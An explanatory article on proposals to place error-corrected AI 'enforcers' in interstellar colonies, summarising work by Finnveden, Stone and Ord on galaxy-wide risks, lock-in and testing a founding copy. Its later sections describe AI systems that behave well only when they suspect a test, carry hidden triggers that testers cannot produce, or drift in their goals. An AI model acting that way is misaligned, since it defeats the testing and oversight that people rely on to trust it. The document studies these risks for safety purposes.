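# Error-corrected AI institutions as a way to keep distant colonies under shared rules

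## The proposal and the distances it has to cover

An error-corrected AI institution is a proposed way to keep human settlements around other stars under shared rules. AI systems would travel with the settlers, stay in each colony permanently, and stop anyone there from committing certain dangerous acts. Every colony would have the same AI with the same goals, and the copies would check one another so that the goals did not change over centuries or even millions of years. Nobody has built anything like this. The idea comes from a small literature on the very long-term future, and it was proposed because the stars are far away and nothing travels faster than light.

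### How late help from Earth would be

Radio signals move at the speed of light, so the distance to a colony determines how long its news takes to reach home. Most of the distances below come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and the width of the galaxy comes from *Our Milky Way Galaxy*, a page by the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO).

| Signal path | One way | Question and answer |
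|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Earth to Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |
| One edge of the Milky Way to the other | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

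The longest communication delay people have managed with a spacecraft is with Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977. On 18 November 2026 it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. A command now takes about 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another day (Greenwood 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). Engineers can run a probe with this delay because its plans do not change while they wait. At its present speed of nearly 38,000 miles per hour, Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as Proxima Centauri.

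A government on Earth could supervise a town on Mars. A signal takes up to 44 minutes to travel there and back, but an inspector could still watch a factory by video and order a shutdown the same afternoon. Supervision from Earth would fail even at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. If a colony there started to build something that the rules forbid, the first visible sign would reach Earth 4.24 years later, and an order to stop would take another 4.24 years to arrive. Any project that takes less than about eight and a half years from its first visible sign to its completion would be finished by then, and the colonists may ignore the order anyway. Remote inspection is also weak because Earth would receive only what the colony transmits or what a telescope can detect at that distance.

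Sending a relief force is slower still. If the colony lies d light-years away and the ships fly at a fraction v of the speed of light, the force arrives d + d/v years after the offence. For Proxima Centauri, that is almost 47 years at a tenth of light speed and about 13 years at half of light speed.

Punishment might deter people who expected to be around for it, but Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay on the government of space, gives two reasons not to rely on it. First, if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Second, none of them would have a clear duty to respond. A punitive expedition would use up resources, and each neighbour would rather stay out of it and strengthen its own defences. The essay deals with whole galaxies, where the delay is longest, but the point about duty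 applies equally between neighbouring stars. Punishment is also useless against an act that kills the punisher. Advocates of AI enforcement worry most about acts of this kind that pose a galaxy-wide risk, meaning a catastrophe that could start in one star system and spread to all the others.

People have governed by slow messages before. According to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, authority once moved at the speed of a person on foot, and runners carried law and warnings between ancient Israelite communities. Empires that could not wait for a runner posted a governor with soldiers in the province. A governor could act on the spot, but he could also take bribes, side with the locals, or die and be replaced by somebody worse. The AI proposal would replace him with software that its advocates hope would avoid these problems.

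### A short comment and the theory behind it

The shortest statement of the proposal comes from a 2025 online discussion of whether spreading to other stars would end in disaster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that it probably would not, because people would find some way to enforce laws. For example, AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from doing certain things. Such a monitor is an *enforcer*, an AI system (or a group of them) that operates in a colony and has the task and the means to uphold the shared rules there.

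Lukas Finnveden, who had already written about long-lived AI institutions, endorsed the example in the same discussion. He thought settling other stars is so hard and slow that very capable AI will probably come first, leaving plenty of time to find a good arrangement. This was on the condition that people solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

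These short remarks in a comment thread do not explain how an enforcer would stay loyal for ten thousand years or what would happen if the colonists fought it. An older theory might fill the gap. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for an extremely long time. Parts of the work began as an unfinished draft by Jess Riedel, who had published *Value lock-in notes* on his website in 2021.

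They use "AGI" to mean AI that could match or beat any given person at every task, at no greater cost. They do not rely on superintelligence. They also do not expect such institutions to become feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop. They ask what well-resourced actors could reasonably develop if those actors wanted stability and were willing to pay for it.

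Given AGI, they make three claims:

1. People could preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions of AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
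3. Such an institution could keep to its goals for millions of years or longer, perhaps for trillions, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers had founded it together and equipped it to defend itself.

One of their sample goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The colonies would need something very similar, a *restraint regime*, which consists of rules that forbid certain dangerous acts and the means to enforce those rules. Another is reverence for some particular religion. The same methods would work for either goal, which is why critics of the idea worry about value lock-in, a state in which powerful actors hold a much narrower range of values than was once possible and are very unlikely to leave it.

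Finnveden and colleagues discuss interstellar distance only briefly. A civilisation could stay within a few neighbouring systems and keep communicating, with a few years' delay. It could also spread across the whole Milky Way, where the distant parts could not communicate, and Finnveden and colleagues see no obstacle to stability there either. If each expedition set out with stable values, each branch could stay true to the original. Branches that met much later might have developed different procedures, but they could settle the differences with algorithms fixed in advance. This argument about copying gives a reason to think that distance need not alter the goals, but it leaves open whether a colony's AI could make anybody obey.

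### How confident the 2022 authors are, and about what

They are confident that information can be preserved and that an already dominant institution could fend off disruption. They are less sure that the AI systems would keep acting on the intended goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of *drift*, a change over time in the goals an AI acts on that the institution's founders did not intend or allow for.

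Their confidence also varies with the period. They are especially confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology, leaving little to unsettle its values. Over billions or trillions of years, the institution would also need enough technical progress to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. It might meet aliens, or encounter unexpected physics, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they claim that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is feasible.

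The strongest of these assurances does not apply to colonies. The case for millions of years of stability assumes a civilisation that stays at home and stops changing, but a regime for colonies presupposes the progress that starflight requires and has to work in places its designers never saw. The regime might still forbid all change after landing, but that would demand much more of the settlers than a ban on a few dangerous acts.

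All of this concerns feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution, but they offer some motives. Many groups could agree that certain catastrophes must not happen even once. Parties that disagree about values could also jointly design an AI that embodies their compromise and arm it to enforce the bargain. An ordinary treaty cannot do this, because a signatory may later change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues expect that getting the powers to agree would be a considerably bigger obstacle than the cost.

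The claim about millions of years also assumes a very favourable starting point, in which the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and only has to keep it. In a colony, *dominance* means enough military and economic strength to defeat any coalition that resists the rules. An institution on Earth could draw on a whole planet's resources to maintain this, but the enforcer in each colony would have to do so alone, with help years away. Finnveden and colleagues add that a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since people beyond its reach could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. Every ship would therefore need an enforcer aboard, even if its owners didn't want one.

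### Why earlier regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes that brought down earlier regimes, without claiming that the list is complete, and argue that each could matter much less in future. They are answering an obvious objection, that no government will ever keep to one set of aims for a million years because none has come close so far.

One cause is succession. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of all Egyptian gods but one, and the old practices gradually returned after his death. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both can be true, since many dictators lose power long before old age, while a regime that outlives its founder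 may change course under the next leader. In any case, AI systems need not age, and an institution with copies in many places could survive the loss of any one of them.

Outside intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. It can also change a society without conquest. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such outsiders. Colonies under one regime would have no hostile neighbours either, apart from aliens and any settlers who had slipped away without an enforcer. This protection comes from unity, so a unified regime of human officials would have it too.

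New technology has changed values too. Agriculture favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. New technology is certain to stop changing values only at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. Before then, the founders would have to forbid some inventions or design enforcers that keep working despite them.

The institution would also have to withstand rebellion. Human rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. An institution that used loyal AI systems to run its own power stations, factories and weapons could survive a general strike, and only an active attack could harm it. Whether such an attack would fail depends, as before, on dominance.

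So making the institution digital removes only the problem of succession. The other three problems become less serious if the regime is also unified, technologically mature or overwhelmingly strong. A digital institution also has a weakness that human governors hardly had, a *shared flaw*, which is a defect present in every copy that makes them all fail in the same situation. Finnveden and colleagues come close to this point when they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about armed threats, because a hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised and much less if it is not.

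### What has to hold

The argument for sending enforcers with settlers has six links.

1. The first copy has to be sound. All enforcers descend from a *founding copy*, the tested version from which the makers copy the rest, and it has to uphold the rules as the makers meant them.
2. The copying has to be exact. An *error-correcting code* stores or sends data with added redundancy, so that a computer can find the damaged parts and restore them.
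3. Conduct has to stay stable. Perfect storage does not guarantee this, because an enforcer must learn about its colony, and learning may bring drift. One remedy is a *reset*, which returns the AI to an earlier, tested state.
4. The copies have to check one another. An important decision might count only when a *quorum*, a required number of copies, agrees on it.
5. The rules need a way to change. An *amendment* is an authorised change to the rules that the enforcers uphold. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.
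6. The enforcer has to be strong enough on the spot, which means dominance in its own colony.

The regime fails if any one of its six links fails, so it can be much less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six would hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 94 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the links are not independent. For example, good checking can correct occasional drift in single copies, because the others outvote the one that has changed, but it cannot correct a flaw in the founding copy, because the checkers have the same flaw.

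## Why one colony's actions could endanger all the others

Buck Shlegeris made his remark about AI monitors in a discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a June 2025 essay by Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London. The essay gives the main reason for wanting enforcers. Stone accepts the common view that settling space is insurance against disasters with a limited reach, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war that ruins one planet but leaves the others unharmed. He counts even exploding stars among these. But some catastrophes might spread by themselves from star to star. More settlements give no protection against those, and each new settlement is one more place where such a catastrophe could start.

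Radio messages between distant colonies would take years, so the colonies would make their decisions separately, and Stone treats them as independent actors. Suppose each has a small chance p per century of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. The chance that at least one of N colonies does so within t centuries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ, which approaches 1 as N or t grows. With a million colonies and a p of one in a billion, it passes 50 per cent after about 69,000 years, less time than light needs to cross the Milky Way. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end immense suffering somewhere, but a careless experiment would have the same effect.

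### What could spread from star to star

Stone listed ten candidates. For each he guessed how likely it is that the laws of physics allow it, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it. These are four of them:

| Candidate | Possible at all | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
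| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

The novelist Charlie Stross pointed out that a single malicious colony could program self-replicating probes to attack every inhabited planet they find. These probes build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. A hostile superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than any human, with destructive goals. Stone feared that even a friendly superintelligence elsewhere could not stop a hostile one, because he expected weapons to eventually overpower defences. Vacuum decay would be a change in the lowest energy state of space, spreading as a bubble at almost the speed of light and destroying everything it reached. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

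The percentages are guesses, as Stone says. He gave most of the exotic physics on his list 10 per cent simply to express ignorance, and added that a conservative figure would be nearer 1 per cent. He also guessed that he had named fewer than half of the real dangers.

If the estimates in the first three rows are taken at face value and treated as independent, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5) that none of those dangers is both real and fatal to a galactic civilisation. Stone has since become much less sure. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) he put the probability that galaxy-wide risks are real and deadly enough at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". He had restated the argument in February 2026 as the "vulnerable universe hypothesis", a name he took from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. By then his four main worries were vacuum decay, self-replicating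 spacecraft, faster-than-light travel, and ideas so harmful and contagious that they could topple any civilisation that heard them.

### Ord's model

Settling more planets protects against some dangers and increases others. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, included both effects in a small model in the discussion of Stone's essay. In his model, each planet has a chance *a* per century of destroying its own civilisation and a chance *b* of destroying everybody's, and all these chances are independent. If at least one planet survives the century, its people resettle the others.

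Civilisation therefore gets through the century only if no planet starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe, which has probability (1 − b)ⁿ for n planets, and if the planets do not all ruin themselves separately, which has probability 1 − aⁿ. The total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ(1 − aⁿ),

or roughly aⁿ + nb while both terms are small. Ord set a at 10 per cent and b at one in a million.

| Planets | All fail separately | At least one destroys everything | Total risk per century |
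|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 105,000 | practically 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six planets. Each further planet adds more risk than it removes, and with about 105,000 planets civilisation is as unsafe as it was with one. Ord called the model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary, but the safest number of planets does not depend much on those numbers. If b were a thousand times smaller, the safest number would rise only from six to nine, because aⁿ shrinks so quickly as n grows.

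The Milky Way has room for far more than nine settled systems. With 100 billion, keeping the total risk near 1 per cent per century requires 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ ≈ nb ≈ 0.01, so each system's risk per century, b, must be about 0.01 / 10¹¹, or 10⁻¹³. Ord thought humanity might get its risk down to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries, but he was unsure whether anyone could reach 10⁻¹³ per system. If the risk per system without enforcers were Ord's one in a million, the enforcers would have to prevent all but one in ten million of the catastrophes that colonies would otherwise start. Even a steady total risk of 1 per cent per century would leave only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, so the risk has to keep falling for humanity to survive indefinitely.

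Ord doubted that adding people raises the risk in the same way as adding star systems. He argued that a galaxy is only as safe as its most irresponsible system, while good government can protect a system from its most irresponsible citizens. Government within each system could therefore reduce the risk, and Ord had long thought that humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution.

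### Six requirements for a government of the galaxy

Stone's 2025 essay sets out what a governing system would have to do to prevent these catastrophes. He includes preventing astronomical suffering, partly because such suffering could give somebody a reason to end everything. The right-hand column below restates each requirement as a task for an enforcer in one colony.

| Requirement for the governing system | Task for the local enforcer |
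|---|---|
| Spread ahead of the settlers or with them | Be aboard the ship, which is up to whoever controls launches |
| Leave nobody a way to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it | Hold out against its own colonists for as long as the colony lasts |
| Know every route to a galaxy-wide risk or to astronomical suffering | Recognise the routes its founders listed, and new ones |
| Observe all activity along those routes | Watch laboratories, factories and large construction projects across the system |
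| Have the power to stop anyone | Keep dominance in the colony |
| Find emerging alien civilisations and absorb them or work with them | Usually nothing, since few colonies would meet any |

An enforcer cannot rely on anyone else for resistance, observation or power, because help is years away. It can get some of its knowledge from the founders, who can draw up a list of dangers before launch and send additions later. But a colony may find a new danger before anyone else does, and its enforcer would then have to recognise the danger unaided. Stone remarked that knowing, seeing and stopping everything comes close to a description of God. He concluded that people may need a superintelligence before they settle other stars, and that they should ban interstellar travel until they have worked out how to govern it.

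Stone's 2026 essay is less absolute. He traces the danger to actors that are powerful, divergent and abundant, and says that removing any one of these features would reduce it. Enforcers could limit power by capping the resources that any colony controls, and having the same AI in every system might make the colonies less divergent. Stone also warns that an enforcer might become corrupt, drift in its values, or start a galaxy-wide catastrophe itself. He sees a deep tension between such an enforcer and free will.

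### Whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the hardest of Stone's main candidates to defend against, so much of the case depends on whether it can happen and whether anybody could cause it. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest energy state of the fields that fill space. Our vacuum might be only metastable, meaning that it is a local low point with a deeper one beyond an energy barrier. Decay begins when a bubble of the deeper state forms that is large enough to grow. In the simplest case, the bubble's energy is 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε, where r is its radius, σ is the energy per unit area of its wall, and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε collapses because shrinking lowers its energy, while a larger one expands.

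Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 specialists about both questions and received 20 replies. The mean probability that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven respondents answered between 70 and 95 per cent because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 per cent or less, mostly because they distrust the theory at the extreme energies involved. The other six answered 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

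The respondents then estimated how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, and five answered 90 per cent or more. The paper reports a mean of 18.8 per cent, but the individual answers it describes imply a higher one, since five answers of at least 90, one of 50 and one of 10 would already bring the mean to at least 25.5 per cent. Either figure is an average of two opposed opinions. Both may also be too low, because some physicists declined to take part for fear of causing alarm about present-day experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to understate the risk.

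The two camps disagree about whether technology could trigger decay when nature has not. Four of those who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have done so, for instance in the heat of the early universe. Those at the other end held that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything physics permits. This persuaded Stone, but Finnveden objected that the laws of physics can allow things that no civilisation could bring about. Physicists can calculate how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

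*Destroying the universe*, a more technical essay, takes an intermediate position. It puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90 per cent and the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger its decay at about 25 per cent. It argues that natural events are strong evidence only about collisions between two particles. Cosmic rays have struck protons with roughly 50 times the collision energy of the largest accelerator on Earth without triggering decay. But a carefully arranged collision of very many particles has never occurred in nature, so the universe's survival is little evidence that one would be safe.

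According to the same essay, the critical bubble would contain less than a kilojoule of energy. Creating it would be difficult because somebody would have to bring a huge number of Higgs bosons together in one coordinated, inward-moving shell. Just producing the particle beams for an attempt would require an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Using microscopic black holes instead would, with existing methods, require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the galaxy. If these are the only ways to do it, an enforcer could watch for enormous construction projects and leave ordinary laboratories alone. A rule that capped only a colony's total energy use might not prevent an attempt.

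### Shared chances and separate ones

These estimates also weaken the claim that catastrophe is almost certain. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ treats the risk in each colony and each century as independent, but whether vacuum decay can be triggered at all is a fact about the universe that is the same for every colony. If q is the probability that it can be triggered, the total risk is q × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ], which never exceeds q. However many colonies there are, the ceiling would be about 25 per cent on the estimate in *Destroying the universe*, while multiplying the survey's two means gives about 9 per cent. Either would still be an enormous risk to a whole galaxy.

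A participant in the 2025 discussion made a similar point with coins, arguing that long survival is evidence that we hold a coin with two heads, so past safety should raise our confidence. Stone replied that a civilisation could not tell such a coin from one that lands tails once in a billion throws, and that with enough colonies the second coin is deadly. This explains why survival so far gives little comfort to a civilisation about to found many colonies, but it does not remove the ceiling.

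Colonies might also make similar choices, for example if they converged on the same morals or ran identical enforcers, although the enforcers could all have the same flaw.

Sharmake, a commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argued that a civilisation could defend against most of the listed dangers or that they depend on shaky physics, so Stone should have written of "tail risks" rather than probable doom. Stone replied that each danger might be dismissed alone, but that together they make it likely that one or two are possible. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the dangers are independent of one another. Several of them require a serious surprise in fundamental physics, so adding more of these to the list raises the overall probability less than it seems to.

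### Attack and defence between the stars

Self-replicating machines and hostile AI require no new physics, but they would have to overcome their targets' defences. Finnveden's best guess was that defenders have the advantage, and he put the probability that attackers do below 50 per cent. To destroy something very far away, an attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, with a narrow laser beam or a precisely aimed rock. The target can avoid this by moving unpredictably. Even from Proxima Centauri, an attacker's last sighting of the target would be about eight and a half years old by the time a laser beam arrived. Finnveden called this just one argument. He also expected an advanced civilisation to notice and destroy self-replicating machines before they became too strong.

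Ships and small habitats can dodge attacks, but a planet follows an orbit that anyone can predict years ahead, so its inhabitants would have to intercept whatever came at them. Defenders would also be vulnerable to machines released in empty space, which could multiply for a long time before attacking. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win, noting that countries took thousands of years to build but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. By 2026 he thought basic physics probably settles the question in favour of defence, though he could not say by how much.

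The philosopher Émile P. Torres published a case against space settlement in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and asked in Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* whether settlement would lead to a dystopia. Torres argued that settlers would develop their own cultures, languages and governments, and in time become different species. With no common authority above them, they would live in permanent fear of one another, as Thomas Hobbes thought people do without a state. In an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), Torres concludes that the probability of human annihilation could rise in a colonised universe.

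The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that war between stars would hardly be worth fighting. Defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces, and they could destroy whatever the invaders came for. Anyone who wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. To pull the stars of the Milky Way apart, Torres's "weapons that could destroy entire galaxies" would need tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as turning more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

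Ćirković has the stronger argument about conventional war, and Finnveden's reasoning supports the same conclusion. But Ćirković's energy calculation proves less than he wants, because an attacker could kill the inhabitants without moving the stars, and vacuum decay would not require such energy. Ćirković also called it irresponsible to assert that our vacuum appears metastable. The later survey supports his objection to certainty, but seven of the 20 specialists put the probability at 70 per cent or higher, so it does not support treating the possibility as fantasy.

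He also argued that aggression comes from natural selection, and that minds able to copy and redesign themselves would stop being aggressive. But in the same reply he predicts that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. This is also selection, and it can happen without inherited aggression if some civilisations spread faster than others.

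Ćirković's moral objection was that an argument against diversity in space is equally an argument against diversity on Earth. He held that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity, and he was repelled by the idea of a ruler who suppresses differences. This objection counts heavily against a regime that makes all colonies alike, but much less against a ban on a few acts, such as building self-replicating weapons, that leaves the settlers free to differ in everything else.

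If defenders have the advantage, enforcers are less necessary, because a malicious colony could not easily destroy its neighbours. But those neighbours could not easily invade it either, so enforcing any rule about what happens inside the colony would depend on an enforcer that was there from the start.

### If no galaxy-wide risk is real

If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, strange matter does not exist and defence always beats attack, there is no case for putting an almost infallible enforcer in every colony, because only dangers that spread required a risk as low as 10⁻¹³ per system. Two weaker reasons for shared rules would remain.

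One danger is that a government around another star could enslave or torture its people for thousands of years. Torres also imagined planets converted into computers that run billions of simulated minds in agony. If defending a colony is easier than attacking it, outsiders who learned of such cruelty could do little to stop it.

The other danger is runaway competition. A participant in the 2025 discussion, drawing on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, worried that colonies that put everything into growth would overtake those that spend part of their wealth on art, leisure or kindness. If defence is easier than attack, the slower colonies could keep the systems they already hold, but the fastest growers would take most of the unclaimed stars. Rules on who may claim new systems could slow this.

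Rules against cruelty or excessive growth would be useful even if some colonies broke them. If all six links of the regime held in 94 per cent of colonies, the enforcers would prevent the forbidden cruelties there, which would be worth a great deal whatever the rest did. The same success rate across 100 billion systems would not be enough against a galaxy-wide risk, because it would leave six billion systems unrestrained and any one of them could endanger all the others. But rules against cruelty or excessive growth would be harder to agree on, since far more people would accept a ban on destroying the galaxy than any particular definition of either. Enforcing them could also be more intrusive. An enforcer might spot a giant accelerator from across the system, but to find suffering minds it would have to inspect what the colonists' computers are running.

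## Aligning and testing the first copy before launch

The founders have to get the first copy right before the first ship leaves, because exact copying preserves any defects. Suppose they want an enforcer that stops anyone from building self-replicating weapons, but it has learned to recognise only designs like those in its training examples. It passes its tests because they use similar designs. A thousand years later, settlers build a weapon that works on a different principle, and the enforcer lets them. An error check on its memory finds nothing because the memory is exactly as the founders left it. A reset restores the same flaw, and the other copies have it too. A correction from Earth would arrive years too late.

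Copying helps the testers in one way, because they can put all their resources into examining one system instead of dividing them among thousands.

### What alignment would mean for an enforcer

Finnveden and colleagues call an AI system aligned with an institution's goal if it meets two conditions. It must pursue the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human would, and any failures must be accidental, never actions chosen to harm the institution. An aligned enforcer might miss a forbidden shipment because it misread a cargo list, but it would never ignore the shipment to help the settlers overthrow the regime.

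An institution with backups in many places can survive many accidents, so Finnveden and colleagues worry mainly about sabotage. But an enforcer that lets a weapon through because of a blind spot still counts as aligned by their definition, since it didn't intend to. Because the risk is galaxy-wide, the founding copy has to be extremely reliable as well as aligned.

The founders could give the institution human goals by copying a human brain into software. Finnveden and colleagues see two problems with this. The copies might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness, and human values change for many reasons that an institution would not want. They also expect AI designed from scratch to arrive before brain copies and to give its makers more control over its goals.

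### Why the founders might have an easier problem

In 2022 nobody had solved the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged many arguments that it could be very difficult. They still thought the founders of a lasting institution could probably succeed, given enough time and money, because they would need to solve only a relatively simple version of it.

Human-level AI seems sufficient for lock-in, so the founders would not have to align anything much more capable than themselves. In a colony, this works only while nobody builds a system smarter than the enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues see the same difficulty on Earth, where an aligned AI may not understand what a more capable unaligned one is doing, so a dominant institution might have to stay at the cutting edge, possibly by prohibiting all superior AI. A colony would then have to ban better AI as well as weapons. The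 settlers would miss out on many advances in medicine and engineering, and the ban would be hard to enforce because a computer is much easier to hide than an accelerator longer than the distance to the Moon.

The founders could instead send an enforcer far above human level, but they would face the usual, harder alignment problem. They might need to send one if the enforcer must recognise dangers in physics that no human has thought of.

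The founders' system also would not need to compete, because a dominant institution can stop others from using unaligned AI. Its own systems could therefore be slow and expensive. The institution could choose a design for being easy to inspect, then spend enormous sums on understanding how the system thinks. Commercial developers have much less time. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to raise its alignment standards first. Founders could spend a century on alignment, unless someone else was about to launch without an enforcer.

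This advantage lasts only until the ship lands. An enforcer chosen because it is easy to inspect might then face a rival that the settlers chose for speed. The enforcer would have to establish its dominance while the colony was still too small to build such a rival.

The last simplification is that the AI need not interpret a ban on weapons of mass destruction perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be enough for the AI to stop every egregious use and interfere with very few normal activities, even if it decides some borderline cases differently from its creators. This is an advantage of a narrow ban over a whole moral outlook. But settlers would have centuries to search for borderline cases that suit them. If the AI wrongly classed one kind of self-copying factory as harmless, anyone who wanted a weapon would build that kind. The AI could also kill people by mistaking something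 harmless for a weapon, for example if it shut down an unfamiliar power plant that kept a colony's air breathable. The founders could reduce both dangers by discussing many kinds of edge cases with the AI before launch.

Aligning and testing the first copy before launch assumes that people get the chance to do so. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if AGI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment, misaligned AI may end up ruling the world, and there may be no time to solve alignment afterwards. A civilisation that is still free to debate AI enforcers has therefore probably solved some version of the problem, but perhaps only for AI that works among people who can watch and correct it.

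### Simulations, interviews and reading the network

The most obvious test is to simulate a situation and see what the system does. Testers can concentrate on situations that are rare in real life. Finnveden and colleagues suggest scenes in which the AI sees suspicious behaviour it should report, or plays a pivotal part in a crisis. For a colony, the testers could add a popular governor who cites a convincing emergency as a reason to suspend the rules.

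A disloyal system might behave well whenever it realised it was in a simulation. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers at least as competent as the system would notice any clue that it could, and could design tests that left it unsure. Their argument depends on keeping the AI at human level. For stronger systems, they express only a hope that it would be enough to increase capability in small steps and have many testers, with more combined computing power than the system, check each decision.

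Because software can be copied, testers could also interview the system far more thoroughly than any human recruit. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an emulated human. Thousands of copies would talk to different partners, some under great stress and some at ease, while others spent years in simulated surroundings. Testers could alter the copies' simulated brain chemistry and search their neural activity for signs of lying. Not all of this would work on an AI that was not modelled on a human. Some of the tests would be seriously unethical to run on a human mind, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems might have morally important interests too.

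The third method is to read the AI's internal computations. Anyone with access can inspect the numbers that make up a neural network, but it is hard to tell what they mean. If testers could interpret these numbers, they could learn why the AI behaved well in a simulation. It would be a warning sign if the AI had been trying to work out whether the situation was real. Testers might even edit its beliefs to make it certain that nobody was testing it, and then see what it did.

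When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, a team at OpenAI had understood a small part of one network in great detail. They expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work of interpreting networks. They concluded that an institution willing to make large sacrifices, and to choose its systems partly for how interpretable they are, could more likely than not achieve a high degree of transparency.

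### Situations that testers cannot produce

Finnveden and colleagues admit that an AI may be able to recognise some situations that its testers cannot create. In their example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers instantly, but finding the primes from their product may be beyond any existing computer. An AI could behave well until someone showed it the two factors of a particular product. It could check them with one multiplication, but testers who did not know the factors could not trigger the bad behaviour in advance.

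Very long inputs cause the same difficulty because simulating them takes a lot of computation. A colony would produce one unintentionally. After three centuries, the enforcer would have more detailed records of a whole society than any simulation had given it, and these could convince it that it was no longer in a test.

To remedy this, Finnveden and colleagues propose reading the system's computations and supervising it whenever it meets an input of this kind. In a colony, the only trustworthy supervisors would be other copies of the enforcer, and almost every input would be new. The founders would therefore depend heavily on having understood the network before launch.

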